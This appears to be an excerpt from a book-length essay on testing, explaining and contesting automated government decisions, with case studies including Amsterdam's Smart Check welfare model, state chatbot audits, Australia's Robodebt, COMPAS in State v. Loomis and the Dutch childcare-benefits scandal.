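Few authorities have tested a system as openly as Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the project from 2019. Caseworkers review every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

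Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for investigation.

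Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, city staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, while the ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model was therefore trained on an unrepresentative sample whose labels partly reflected the opinions of the officials it was supposed to improve on.

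The city chose its measure of fairness in advance. It wanted the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged to be the same in each group, so that every group would bear the burden of needless investigation equally. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, obtained figures from the city that show how much depends on this choice. For the first version of the model they were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
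|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58 percent | 53.04 percent |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70 percent | 17.68 percent |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86 percent | 43.88 percent |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60 percent | 33.33 percent |

The first three rows suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. No adjustment could have resolved this disagreement, because when groups have different true error rates, making one of these measures more equal generally makes another less equal. The third row shows the risk to an honest applicant, which seems to me a better measure of the harm than the city's. The city's measure also counts people whose applications really had errors, so a group with many such people can look well treated even if the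 model treats its honest members badly.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers, who tended to wrongly flag more Dutch nationals and more women.

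The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and suspicion. The gap almost disappeared on the test data, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

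A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop scoring applicants altogether. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city put nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. It flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. The extra flags probably came from a cut-off set too low, since the model was trained on data in which errors were common. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

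The project's page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account of the city's final evaluation. According to the page, the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. These accounts conflict on performance, and the city's numbers are hard to check because the sources disagree on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with.

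"Inconclusive" is probably a fair verdict on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A 22 percent higher risk for women would then mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. If the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in seven. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many. The team had asked for another 12 months, which might have been nearly enough.

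Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions had also shown bias in its own measurements.

Amsterdam reasonably stopped using the model on real applicants, but the city could have kept running it silently beside the caseworkers, as it had before the pilot, until it had enough cases to know whether the model or the caseworkers were worse. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, since it found a serious bias without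 harming anybody. But the pilot supports her view, because the model that passed the test behaved differently with new applicants.

### An audit of 25 state chatbots

Anyone can test a public chatbot without a city's cooperation. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the unemployment or general websites of 25 American states and asked each of them three questions. Fourteen gave a useful answer to "How do I file for unemployment insurance?" Eight could say which documents a claimant needs. Only six gave a directly relevant answer about whether someone who quit because of health problems could qualify. New Jersey's chatbot answered the question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead a claimant to think that unemployment insurance had ended too.

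Most of these chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five states' chatbots seemed to use generative AI and did much better, so Ho and colleagues gave them a harder test of eleven questions.

| State | Correct answers out of 11 | What happened on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | One wrong answer |
| Mississippi | 10 | One wrong answer |
| Florida | 9 | One wrong answer, one unanswered |
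| Michigan | 7 | One wrong answer, three unanswered |
| South Dakota | 3 | Five unanswered, one contradictory answer, two with figures nobody could verify |

Most of the mistakes involved numbers and dates. Florida requires total earnings of at least 1.5 times the claimant's best quarter. Its chatbot stated the rule correctly but then said that $7,000 in total earnings was not enough for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when $4,500 would have been enough. A claimant would have little reason to doubt an answer that quoted the right rule. The answers to questions about reasons for leaving a job were good, though one might expect those questions to be harder for software.

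An audit like this is good evidence that a fault exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. Even if the eleven questions had been a random sample, one wrong answer would be consistent with an error rate as high as 36 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the auditors chose some questions that language models often get wrong. The results also go out of date. Indiana's chatbot contradicted the state's handbook on several questions in August 2024 and got ten out of eleven right in the later audit.

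For a state that wants to know whether its chatbot is good enough, Ho and colleagues describe a staged cycle:

1. Measure the existing call centre, including how many people call, what they ask, how satisfied they are and, from a random sample, how often staff give the right answer.
2. Choose a tool that fits the problem. If most callers want to know the status of their claim, a simple web page may help more than a chatbot.
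3. Run a pilot with a small, representative group of users, check a random sample of the answers, and keep measuring the call centre.
4. Compare the two, allowing for differences in what people ask, and then decide whether to expand.

Ho and colleagues found no public figures on the accuracy of either the chatbots or the call centres that states use to serve food-assistance and unemployment claimants. Most of the chatbots they examined appeared to have launched without a limited pilot.

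The comparison in the last step is easy to get wrong when the chatbot and staff handle different mixes of questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones correctly, while staff manage 97 and 80 percent. If people save the hard questions for staff, 90 percent of the chatbot's questions might be easy, compared with 40 percent of the staff's. The chatbot would then be right 92.5 percent of the time overall and staff 86.8 percent, even though staff are more accurate on both kinds of question.

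Call volume can also make a useful chatbot look like a failure. If 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 call, a chatbot may serve the other 5,000 and leave the phones as busy as before. That would be a success if the answers were right, but user satisfaction can't show that they were. In a British experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, people using chatbots took slightly longer to find information but felt the task was easier and trusted AI more afterwards.

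### What the law requires before use

Canada, the US federal government and the European Union have all written rules that require some assessment before an authority relies on software to make important decisions about people.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system and the people it affects, and publish the result before the system goes live. The resulting risk score puts the system at one of four levels. From the second level up, outside experts must review the system, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department must also have processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias and for monitoring results. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and reporting enough safeguards takes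 15 percent off the risk score, which can move the system down a level.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency but outside the project review it, and set up monitoring and appeals. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements. The memorandum says testing should include "real-world conditions".

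The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. The provider must test such a system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand and declare its accuracy. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the Act, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 because the technical standards for providers were not ready, so an authority buying a system now may not have to comply yet.

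| | Canada's directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Anything that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including fixed rules | AI that is the main basis for a high-impact decision | AI in listed high-risk uses, but not software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Main exemptions | National security systems and systems still in testing | National security systems and limited pilots | Narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
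| Waivers and extra time | Older systems had until June 2026 to meet the revised rules of 2025 | An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work | Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 |
| Who reads the results | The public; the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve systems at the highest level | Agency officials; the budget office and the public learn of waivers | The national regulator receives the rights assessment; a public database lists most systems |

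If Dana's authority were a Canadian federal department, the directive would cover its averaging rule. The EU Act probably would not cover it, since nobody trained a model. M-25-21 would not apply to an American state agency. State guidance is less detailed. New York lists using AI "without thorough testing to confirm accuracy" among its examples of unacceptable conduct, and California tells agencies to test models adequately before deployment.

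None of the three sets a maximum error rate or a minimum sample, or requires anyone to recheck the cases that a system did not flag, so those decisions are left to the authority. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, reports that Amsterdam completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The entry still says that the model is better than staff at assessing which applications to investigate and treats most groups more equally. The city learned that these claims were wrong, or at least uncertain, only by checking what happened to real applications.

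Any of these rules would produce much more useful assessments if it also required the authority to publish how many decisions it had sampled, who had reassessed them and on what evidence, and the highest rate of wrongful refusals or accusations consistent with the result, both overall and for each group at particular risk. This would fit on one page, and a reader who knew the 3/*n* rule could check most of it.

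## Whether the person affected can show that a decision is wrong

A presumption that software works is fair only if people can rebut it when it is wrong. In a benefits case, a claimant has to receive notice of the decision, learn the reasons, obtain the data, find the fault or pay someone who can, reach a body that will reconsider the case, and do all this before a deadline passes or her money runs out. If each of these six steps stopped only one in five of the people who reached it, about 26 percent of those with a good case would get through them all (0.8^6). Agency B, the imaginary agency with 1,000 mistakes and an appeal system, had to correct more than 90 percent of its mistakes to end up more accurate than its rival. For that to happen, each step would have to let through more than 98 of every 100 people.

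### How Robodebt created a debt

Dana's case closely resembles Robodebt, the scheme Australia ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover alleged overpayments of benefits. Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, pays many students and unemployed people every fortnight, and the amount depends on their earnings in that fortnight. Since 2001 it had compared the earnings people reported with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. When the two did not match, staff asked the person to explain and, if that failed, asked the employer or the bank, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020). Browne and Brumby-Rendell are lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, and ran the case that ended the scheme.

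Under Robodebt, Centrelink stopped asking employers. If the person did not explain the mismatch, Centrelink spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as their income. It could now raise 20,000 potential debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

Deanna Amato worked for the same café company throughout the financial year from July 2011 to June 2012. She was full-time until February, when she became a student and went casual, and she received a student benefit for six fortnights between April and June. Both sides in her lawsuit later agreed on how the department had worked out her debt, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019):

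1. The department divided her pay for the year, $24,811, by 366 days to get $67.79 a day.
2. It multiplied the daily figure by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight.
3. It replaced the income she had reported for each fortnight with $949.05, which was almost four times what she had earned.
4. On that income she would have qualified for only about $63 of the $480 or so that she received each fortnight, so the department counted the other $417 as overpaid.
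5. Over seven fortnights this came to $2,924.28, and the department added a penalty of $291.10.

The alleged debt was more than the $2,882.20 Amato had received in total, because the calculation included a fortnight for which Centrelink had paid her nothing. The department corrected that mistake in 2019 but still demanded $2,504.42 plus a fee.

Her actual pay records showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others, so on balance it owed her $485. The department told her that she owed $1.48 and that it would waive the debt. A freedom of information request revealed the underpayment.

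Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that 79 percent of the people caught by Robodebt were on unemployment, youth or student payments, and that people on these payments tend to have casual and unstable work. An expert witness to the royal commission on the scheme pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a wrong figure, because Australia's academic year doesn't match its July-to-June tax year.

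### Notice, payslips and the burden of proof

Amato did not know about the debt for almost a year. Centrelink sent eight letters to a flat she had left in 2014, three years before the first letter. She had no duty to update her address because she no longer received benefits. The post office reported that it had delivered the first letter and returned the second. In February 2018 an officer called twice, left messages, and raised the debt 27 hours after the first call. That September the government took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address on a government website, but nobody sent the letters again. She found out in January 2019, when her accountant told her where the refund had gone.

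People who did receive the letters had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier, and Centrelink often refused to reconsider a debt until they produced them. Under its written instructions, officers also could not use the income a person had originally reported unless they verified it by speaking to that person. An officer who could not reach Amato therefore had to disregard the only evidence on file about the fortnights in question and rely on the average.

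The department could have obtained the records much more easily than Amato could, because it had legal power to demand them. After she sued, it wrote to her employer and her bank on July 9, 2019. The employer replied in seven days and the bank in fourteen. In Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), her lawyers argued that the scheme unlawfully reversed the burden of proof. Under the Social Security Act, a debt existed only if the person had not been entitled to the money, so officials needed a rational basis for believing this before they demanded repayment, and a person's failure to answer a letter could not be that basis.

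### The tribunal decisions that nobody saw

People could challenge a Robodebt debt, and those who got far enough usually did well. In a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Justice Kyrou, who was president of the tribunal that heard the appeals, reported that 431 of its first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averaging and about 114 accepted it, a ratio of nearly four to one against the department. But the tribunal made only about one such decision for every 800 people with an averaged debt. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that only 1.1 percent of debts went through the earlier stage of formal internal review, and that many of the reviewing officers simply averaged the income again.

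Few people appealed, and their successes did not help anyone else. The tribunal heard these cases in private, without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 one member, Professor Terry Carney, asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left out two of the questions. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge him, so the department accepted the result in that case. It did not mention the ruling in later cases and continued averaging. In May 2018 an official recommended against appealing another loss because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

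In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took the first test case to the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, who had a debt of $3,725.04. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated again, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found no debt. The government argued that the court now had nothing to decide. Her lawyers sued for Amato in June so that the court could still rule on the issue.

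In November 2019, two weeks before Amato's hearing, the government told staff to stop raising debts based only on averaged income. It then conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, as Victoria Legal Aid recounts. The court's orders of November 27 recorded that it was irrational to conclude she owed money, because the officer had no evidence that she earned equal amounts each fortnight and her reported income was evidence that she did not. Because the two sides agreed on the orders, no judge ruled on the argument that the scheme reversed the burden of proof.

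The government had asserted at least $1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the class action that followed. About 381,000 of them (88 percent) had paid some or all of the money. An official in 2018 could have taken those payments as a sign that the debts were real.

Michigan's low rate of appeals was just as misleading. People took only about 7 percent of the fraud findings through the appeals process, and the state later reversed 70 percent of the rest.

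### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Amato's lawyers could explain averaging in a sentence, but a more complicated formula is much harder to challenge because the claimant first has to find out what it does. In 2016, Arkansas stopped relying on visiting nurses' judgement to decide how much home care disabled people on Medicaid needed and used an algorithm instead. Calo and Citron report that nearly half of the recipients were worse off and that some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

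The case of the amputee who lost care because he had "no foot problems" illustrates why an ordinary review could miss the fault. A reviewer who checked the form would have found the answer true, because the mistake was in how the algorithm used it. Colin Lecher's 2018 reporting for The Verge described two other errors that the litigation exposed. The algorithm did not account properly for diabetes, and the vendor had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The people affected could not have found either error by checking their own forms.

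The plaintiffs won without having to show how many hours of care each of them should have had. One lawsuit, in federal court, challenged the notices telling people about the cuts. A state court ruling ended the system, in *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas Department of Human Services*, although Calo and Citron credit a federal court. The state judge first temporarily barred the agency from using the algorithm on the plaintiffs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 he barred the agency from using the algorithm at all, because the agency had adopted it without properly notifying the public.

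The plaintiffs won completely, but they won because the state had not given proper public notice of its formula. A state that gave proper notice of an equally bad formula would have survived this argument. Calo and Citron noted in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a court in Idaho examined the formula in a software tool that the state's health department used to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of the budgets fell sharply in 2011, and the state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho obtained it by suing, so its experts could test it. The department had built the formula from past records, but had thrown out about two thirds of them because they had so many mistakes and gaps.

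In 2016 the federal judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the tool was arbitrary and denied people due process. He required the state to test it regularly and to ensure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had someone to help. Under the settlement that followed, the state restored people's budgets to their highest level since July 2011 while it developed a new method.

The Idaho case began in 2012, so the plaintiffs waited four years for that ruling. They could wait that long because the court had ordered the state early on to stop the cuts temporarily, as the Arkansas judge also did. Without such an order, someone who needs help to eat or use the toilet may go without enough of it during the case, even if she eventually wins.

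### *State v. Loomis* and the secret risk score

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret.

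Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the software had produced it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that the score came from his own answers and his public criminal record, so he could check that the inputs were right. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court did restrict the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and every sentencing report that contains one must warn the judge of the following:

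- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it against Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies suggest that it rates too many defendants from ethnic minorities as high risk.
- The state has to monitor and adjust such tools as populations change.
- The makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

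A judge can learn from the warnings to be careful with every score, but not whether a particular score is too high. A defendant who can see only the inputs is in the same position as the Arkansas amputee. A case from New York suggests that even finding a wrong input may not be enough to challenge a score successfully. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, has described how a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found that one of the answers behind the score was wrong, but he could not show how much it mattered because the weights were secret.

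The Wisconsin court had good reason to think that the score mattered less in Loomis's case than the formulas did in Idaho and Houston, where the number largely decided the outcome. Sentencing has always involved opaque judgements, such as a probation officer's impression of the defendant, but a lawyer can question the officer. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the judges got few answers when they asked how COMPAS worked, and that the court had nevertheless refused to let Northpointe file a brief. A judge who could examine a formula in private could at least test a company's claim that the weights are sound without making them public.

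### What rights to an explanation add

English courts have been more willing than Wisconsin's to order disclosure. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe three cases. In the first, a man challenged the legal aid agency's offer of lawyers' fees for his criminal defence. The High Court held the offer invalid because the agency had refused to disclose the calculator behind it, a refusal the court called "untenable". In the second, a drug company won the right to a working copy of the model that officials had used to judge whether its medicines were worth the cost. In the third, a London council had to explain the mathematical tool behind its personal care budgets, although the judges accepted that this would be a real burden.

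Unlike these claimants, many people do not know that an authority has used a tool in their case. According to an account published by the Legal Action Group, the Home Office uses software to decide which couples to investigate for sham marriage, and the people affected may receive only a letter telling them that an investigation has begun. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, spent two years on freedom of information requests to learn how the software worked. It found that the tool was a machine-learning model with eight criteria, of which the Home Office disclosed only two, the couple's difference in age and their shared travel. By early 2023 the tool used six criteria, and nobody had told the charity which had been removed, so the evidence it had collected may have been out of date.

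In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice gave the fullest account so far of what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit check found her too risky. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm or a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be.

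That kind of explanation would be very useful to Dana. If the authority told her that having no wages on record from July to December would have cleared her, she could see at once that the software had recorded wages for her in months when she had none. It would be less useful to someone in Loomis's position, who could learn that a shorter criminal record would have lowered his score but not whether the tool gave his record the right weight.

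The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information containing trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on officials and judges being able to understand the information.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of a high-risk AI system. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the proposed delay to the Act's rules on such systems makes the date uncertain. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, loosened some restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations could previously make significant decisions entirely by machine only in limited situations, such as when a law authorised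 it or the person explicitly consented. The new Act generally allows such decisions if the organisation offers certain safeguards, except when they use sensitive data such as health records.

Amato's case is a useful test of all three. The last column of the table assumes that the law in question had covered her.

| | When it applies | What the person can get | Would it have covered Amato's debt? |
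|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A machine alone makes a decision with serious effects, or a person draws strongly on the machine's score | The principles the system applied to her data, in plain terms | Probably, because the officer relied heavily on the calculation |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | An authority bases such a decision on a listed high-risk AI system | The role the AI played and the main elements of the decision | No, because averaging is a fixed rule and not AI |
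| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, and review by a person | Possibly, if a court thought the officer's check was a formality |

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned the right to an explanation, which people have to invoke. They cannot do so if they don't know about the decision, for example because the letters went to an old address. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) ask for more than explanations. They want agencies to notify people that software helped to decide their case, keep every version of a system so that they can reproduce old decisions, and stop contractors from using trade secrets to block challenges. They also want people to be able to raise relevant facts that the software ignored, such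 as an amputation that the form had no box for.

### Appeals, group actions, audits and candour

Individual appeals work best for errors specific to one person, since the claimant knows the facts and the correction affects nobody else. When the fault is in the method, an appeal is a weak remedy even if the claimant wins, because the authority can pay her, as Centrelink effectively did with Masterton, and keep using the method on everyone else. This costs the authority much less than losing a ruling.

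Group litigation makes this tactic harder, because settling with one person does not end the case. It also spreads the cost. Reasonable legal costs in the Robodebt class action came to $8.4 million, or about $13 for each of its 648,000 members. Even a hundredth of that total would have been too much for one person to spend contesting a debt of $3,000. The judge, Bernard Murphy, doubted that the case could have gone ahead if the law firm Gordon Legal had not worked without a guaranteed fee and promised to cover the government's costs if it lost. Courts do not always allow a group to sue, and the four remaining plaintiffs in the federal MiDAS case were refused. A class action also usually comes after the harm. In Australia the class action won compensation, but a publicly funded test case for a single student had already stopped the averaging.

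An audit can find faults that neither the claimant nor her lawyer knows how to look for. In British judicial review, where courts decide whether official acts are lawful, a public authority has a duty of candour, which requires it to disclose the relevant facts fully and fairly. In *The Inscrutable Code*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) propose making an audit of the algorithm part of that duty. Without an audit, even an honest authority may have nothing to disclose. South Wales Police, for example, could not have told Ed Bridges how biased their facial recognition software was, because they had never checked. A court could suspend the disputed decision until the audit results were available. The main weakness is that the duty begins only when somebody sues, so Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also want assessments before an authority starts using a system.

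Candour also depends on what happens to an authority that breaks the rule. Australia's department already had to behave as a model litigant, and in Kyrou's view this required it to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases. It did not tell the tribunal, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Under the new law, which Kyrou describes, the president must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law and must tell ministers about systemic problems. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president can also refer an important case to a senior panel, and most other members must take account of the panel's decision in similar cases. Kyrou is confident that these powers would have stopped Robodebt, probably by March 2017. Publication alone would have made a large difference, because lawyers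 elsewhere could have cited Carney's reasons. But an agency can still concede the cases that threaten its position before the panel decides them, and members might have disagreed for some time, since 114 decisions accepted averaging.

A more direct remedy would be to make a successful appeal count for other people with the same problem. Landau and colleagues suggest that a high rate of challenges should prompt an agency to redesign a system or even shut it down. A legislature could go further by requiring an authority to act once a tribunal finds that its method, rather than a personal detail, caused an error. Unless it appealed promptly and won, the authority would have to stop using the method, identify everyone affected and recheck their cases. The claimant would still have to find the first error, but the authority would then have to show that its other decisions were right. It already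 has the names, the records and the power to ask employers for payslips.

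## Who answers and who pays when a system fails

When critics ask who is responsible for an automated decision, authorities usually reply that an official reviewed it. The official is supposed to catch the software's mistakes and answer for any that get through. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of those mistakes, and in past scandals they seldom knew enough about the software to answer for it.

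### What reviewers catch

Suppose an authority wants at least 80 percent of its fraud accusations to be right. In the invented example of 100,000 claims, the software flagged 1,800 dishonest claimants and 4,900 honest ones. Even if reviewers confirmed every real fraud, they could wrongly accuse at most 450 honest claimants, so they would have to clear about 91 percent of the honest claimants flagged.

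Questioning a system's flag is difficult for someone who assumes that the flag means something. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop checking other information automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flying task, in which some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to report a problem. Those participants noticed 59 percent of the unreported problems, while people working without the aid noticed 97 percent of the same problems.

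Reviewers can also ignore software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Ignoring a tool improves decisions only if people do it when the tool is wrong. Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to judge pretrial case files with or without a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports other research in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

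The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

Evidence that people defer more to machines than to humans is mixed. In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow either adviser when the advice matched ethnic stereotypes. That pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

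Most controlled studies also use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. Michigan offers some evidence from real cases. In the state's final review, fraud findings that had gone to an investigator held up much better than those MiDAS made alone. The investigators probably helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. But the state still reversed 44 percent of the findings investigators had handled, so their review was a poor safeguard.

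### When review protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they do harm because people cannot provide the oversight they require. An agency that faces objections to a doubtful tool can promise that an official will make the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. The promise makes the tool acceptable without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official. Similarly, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* allowed secret risk scores in sentencing on condition that judges received warnings about them.

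Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human review it relies on is effective. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

This does not mean that authorities should remove the reviewers. A reviewer can do well if she has information the software lacks, as the child-protection workers in Colorado did, and enough time and authority to disagree. An official who reads Dana's payslips after she appeals meets these conditions, unlike one who has only ten minutes and the software's own summary.

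### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

EU law has made it harder for an organisation to rely on a nominal human decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that these restrictions did not apply to it because it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

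The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would owe the woman an explanation without having the information to give one, and SCHUFA would have no duty to give her the information it held.

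The same reasoning should apply to a public body that buys a score from a vendor and nearly always follows it. But the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. An official who agrees with the software 95 percent of the time may be signing whatever appears on the screen, or may have checked the recommendations against payroll records and found them sound. To show that its officials really decide, an authority would need records of what they looked at as well as how often they disagreed with the software.

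The ruling is less certain to cover a score that only selects a file for checking, since selection may not seriously affect anyone. Selection did seriously affect people in the Netherlands, because the checks could lead to suspended payments and very large debts.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and works out later what they were entitled to. In 2013, after news reports that Bulgarian gangs had claimed Dutch benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded stricter checks. The authority began giving each new application a risk score, using a model trained on past applications that the authority had judged correct or incorrect. Until October 2018, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. The national data protection regulator found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 it fined the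 tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They therefore had no specific suspicion to test and dismiss, and the natural course was to look for anything wrong with the paperwork.

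A small fault in the paperwork could be ruinous. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and could account for all but €300 of her own contribution might owe the full €12,000. The authority refused ordinary payment plans to people it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence, and it often applied that label with little evidence. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

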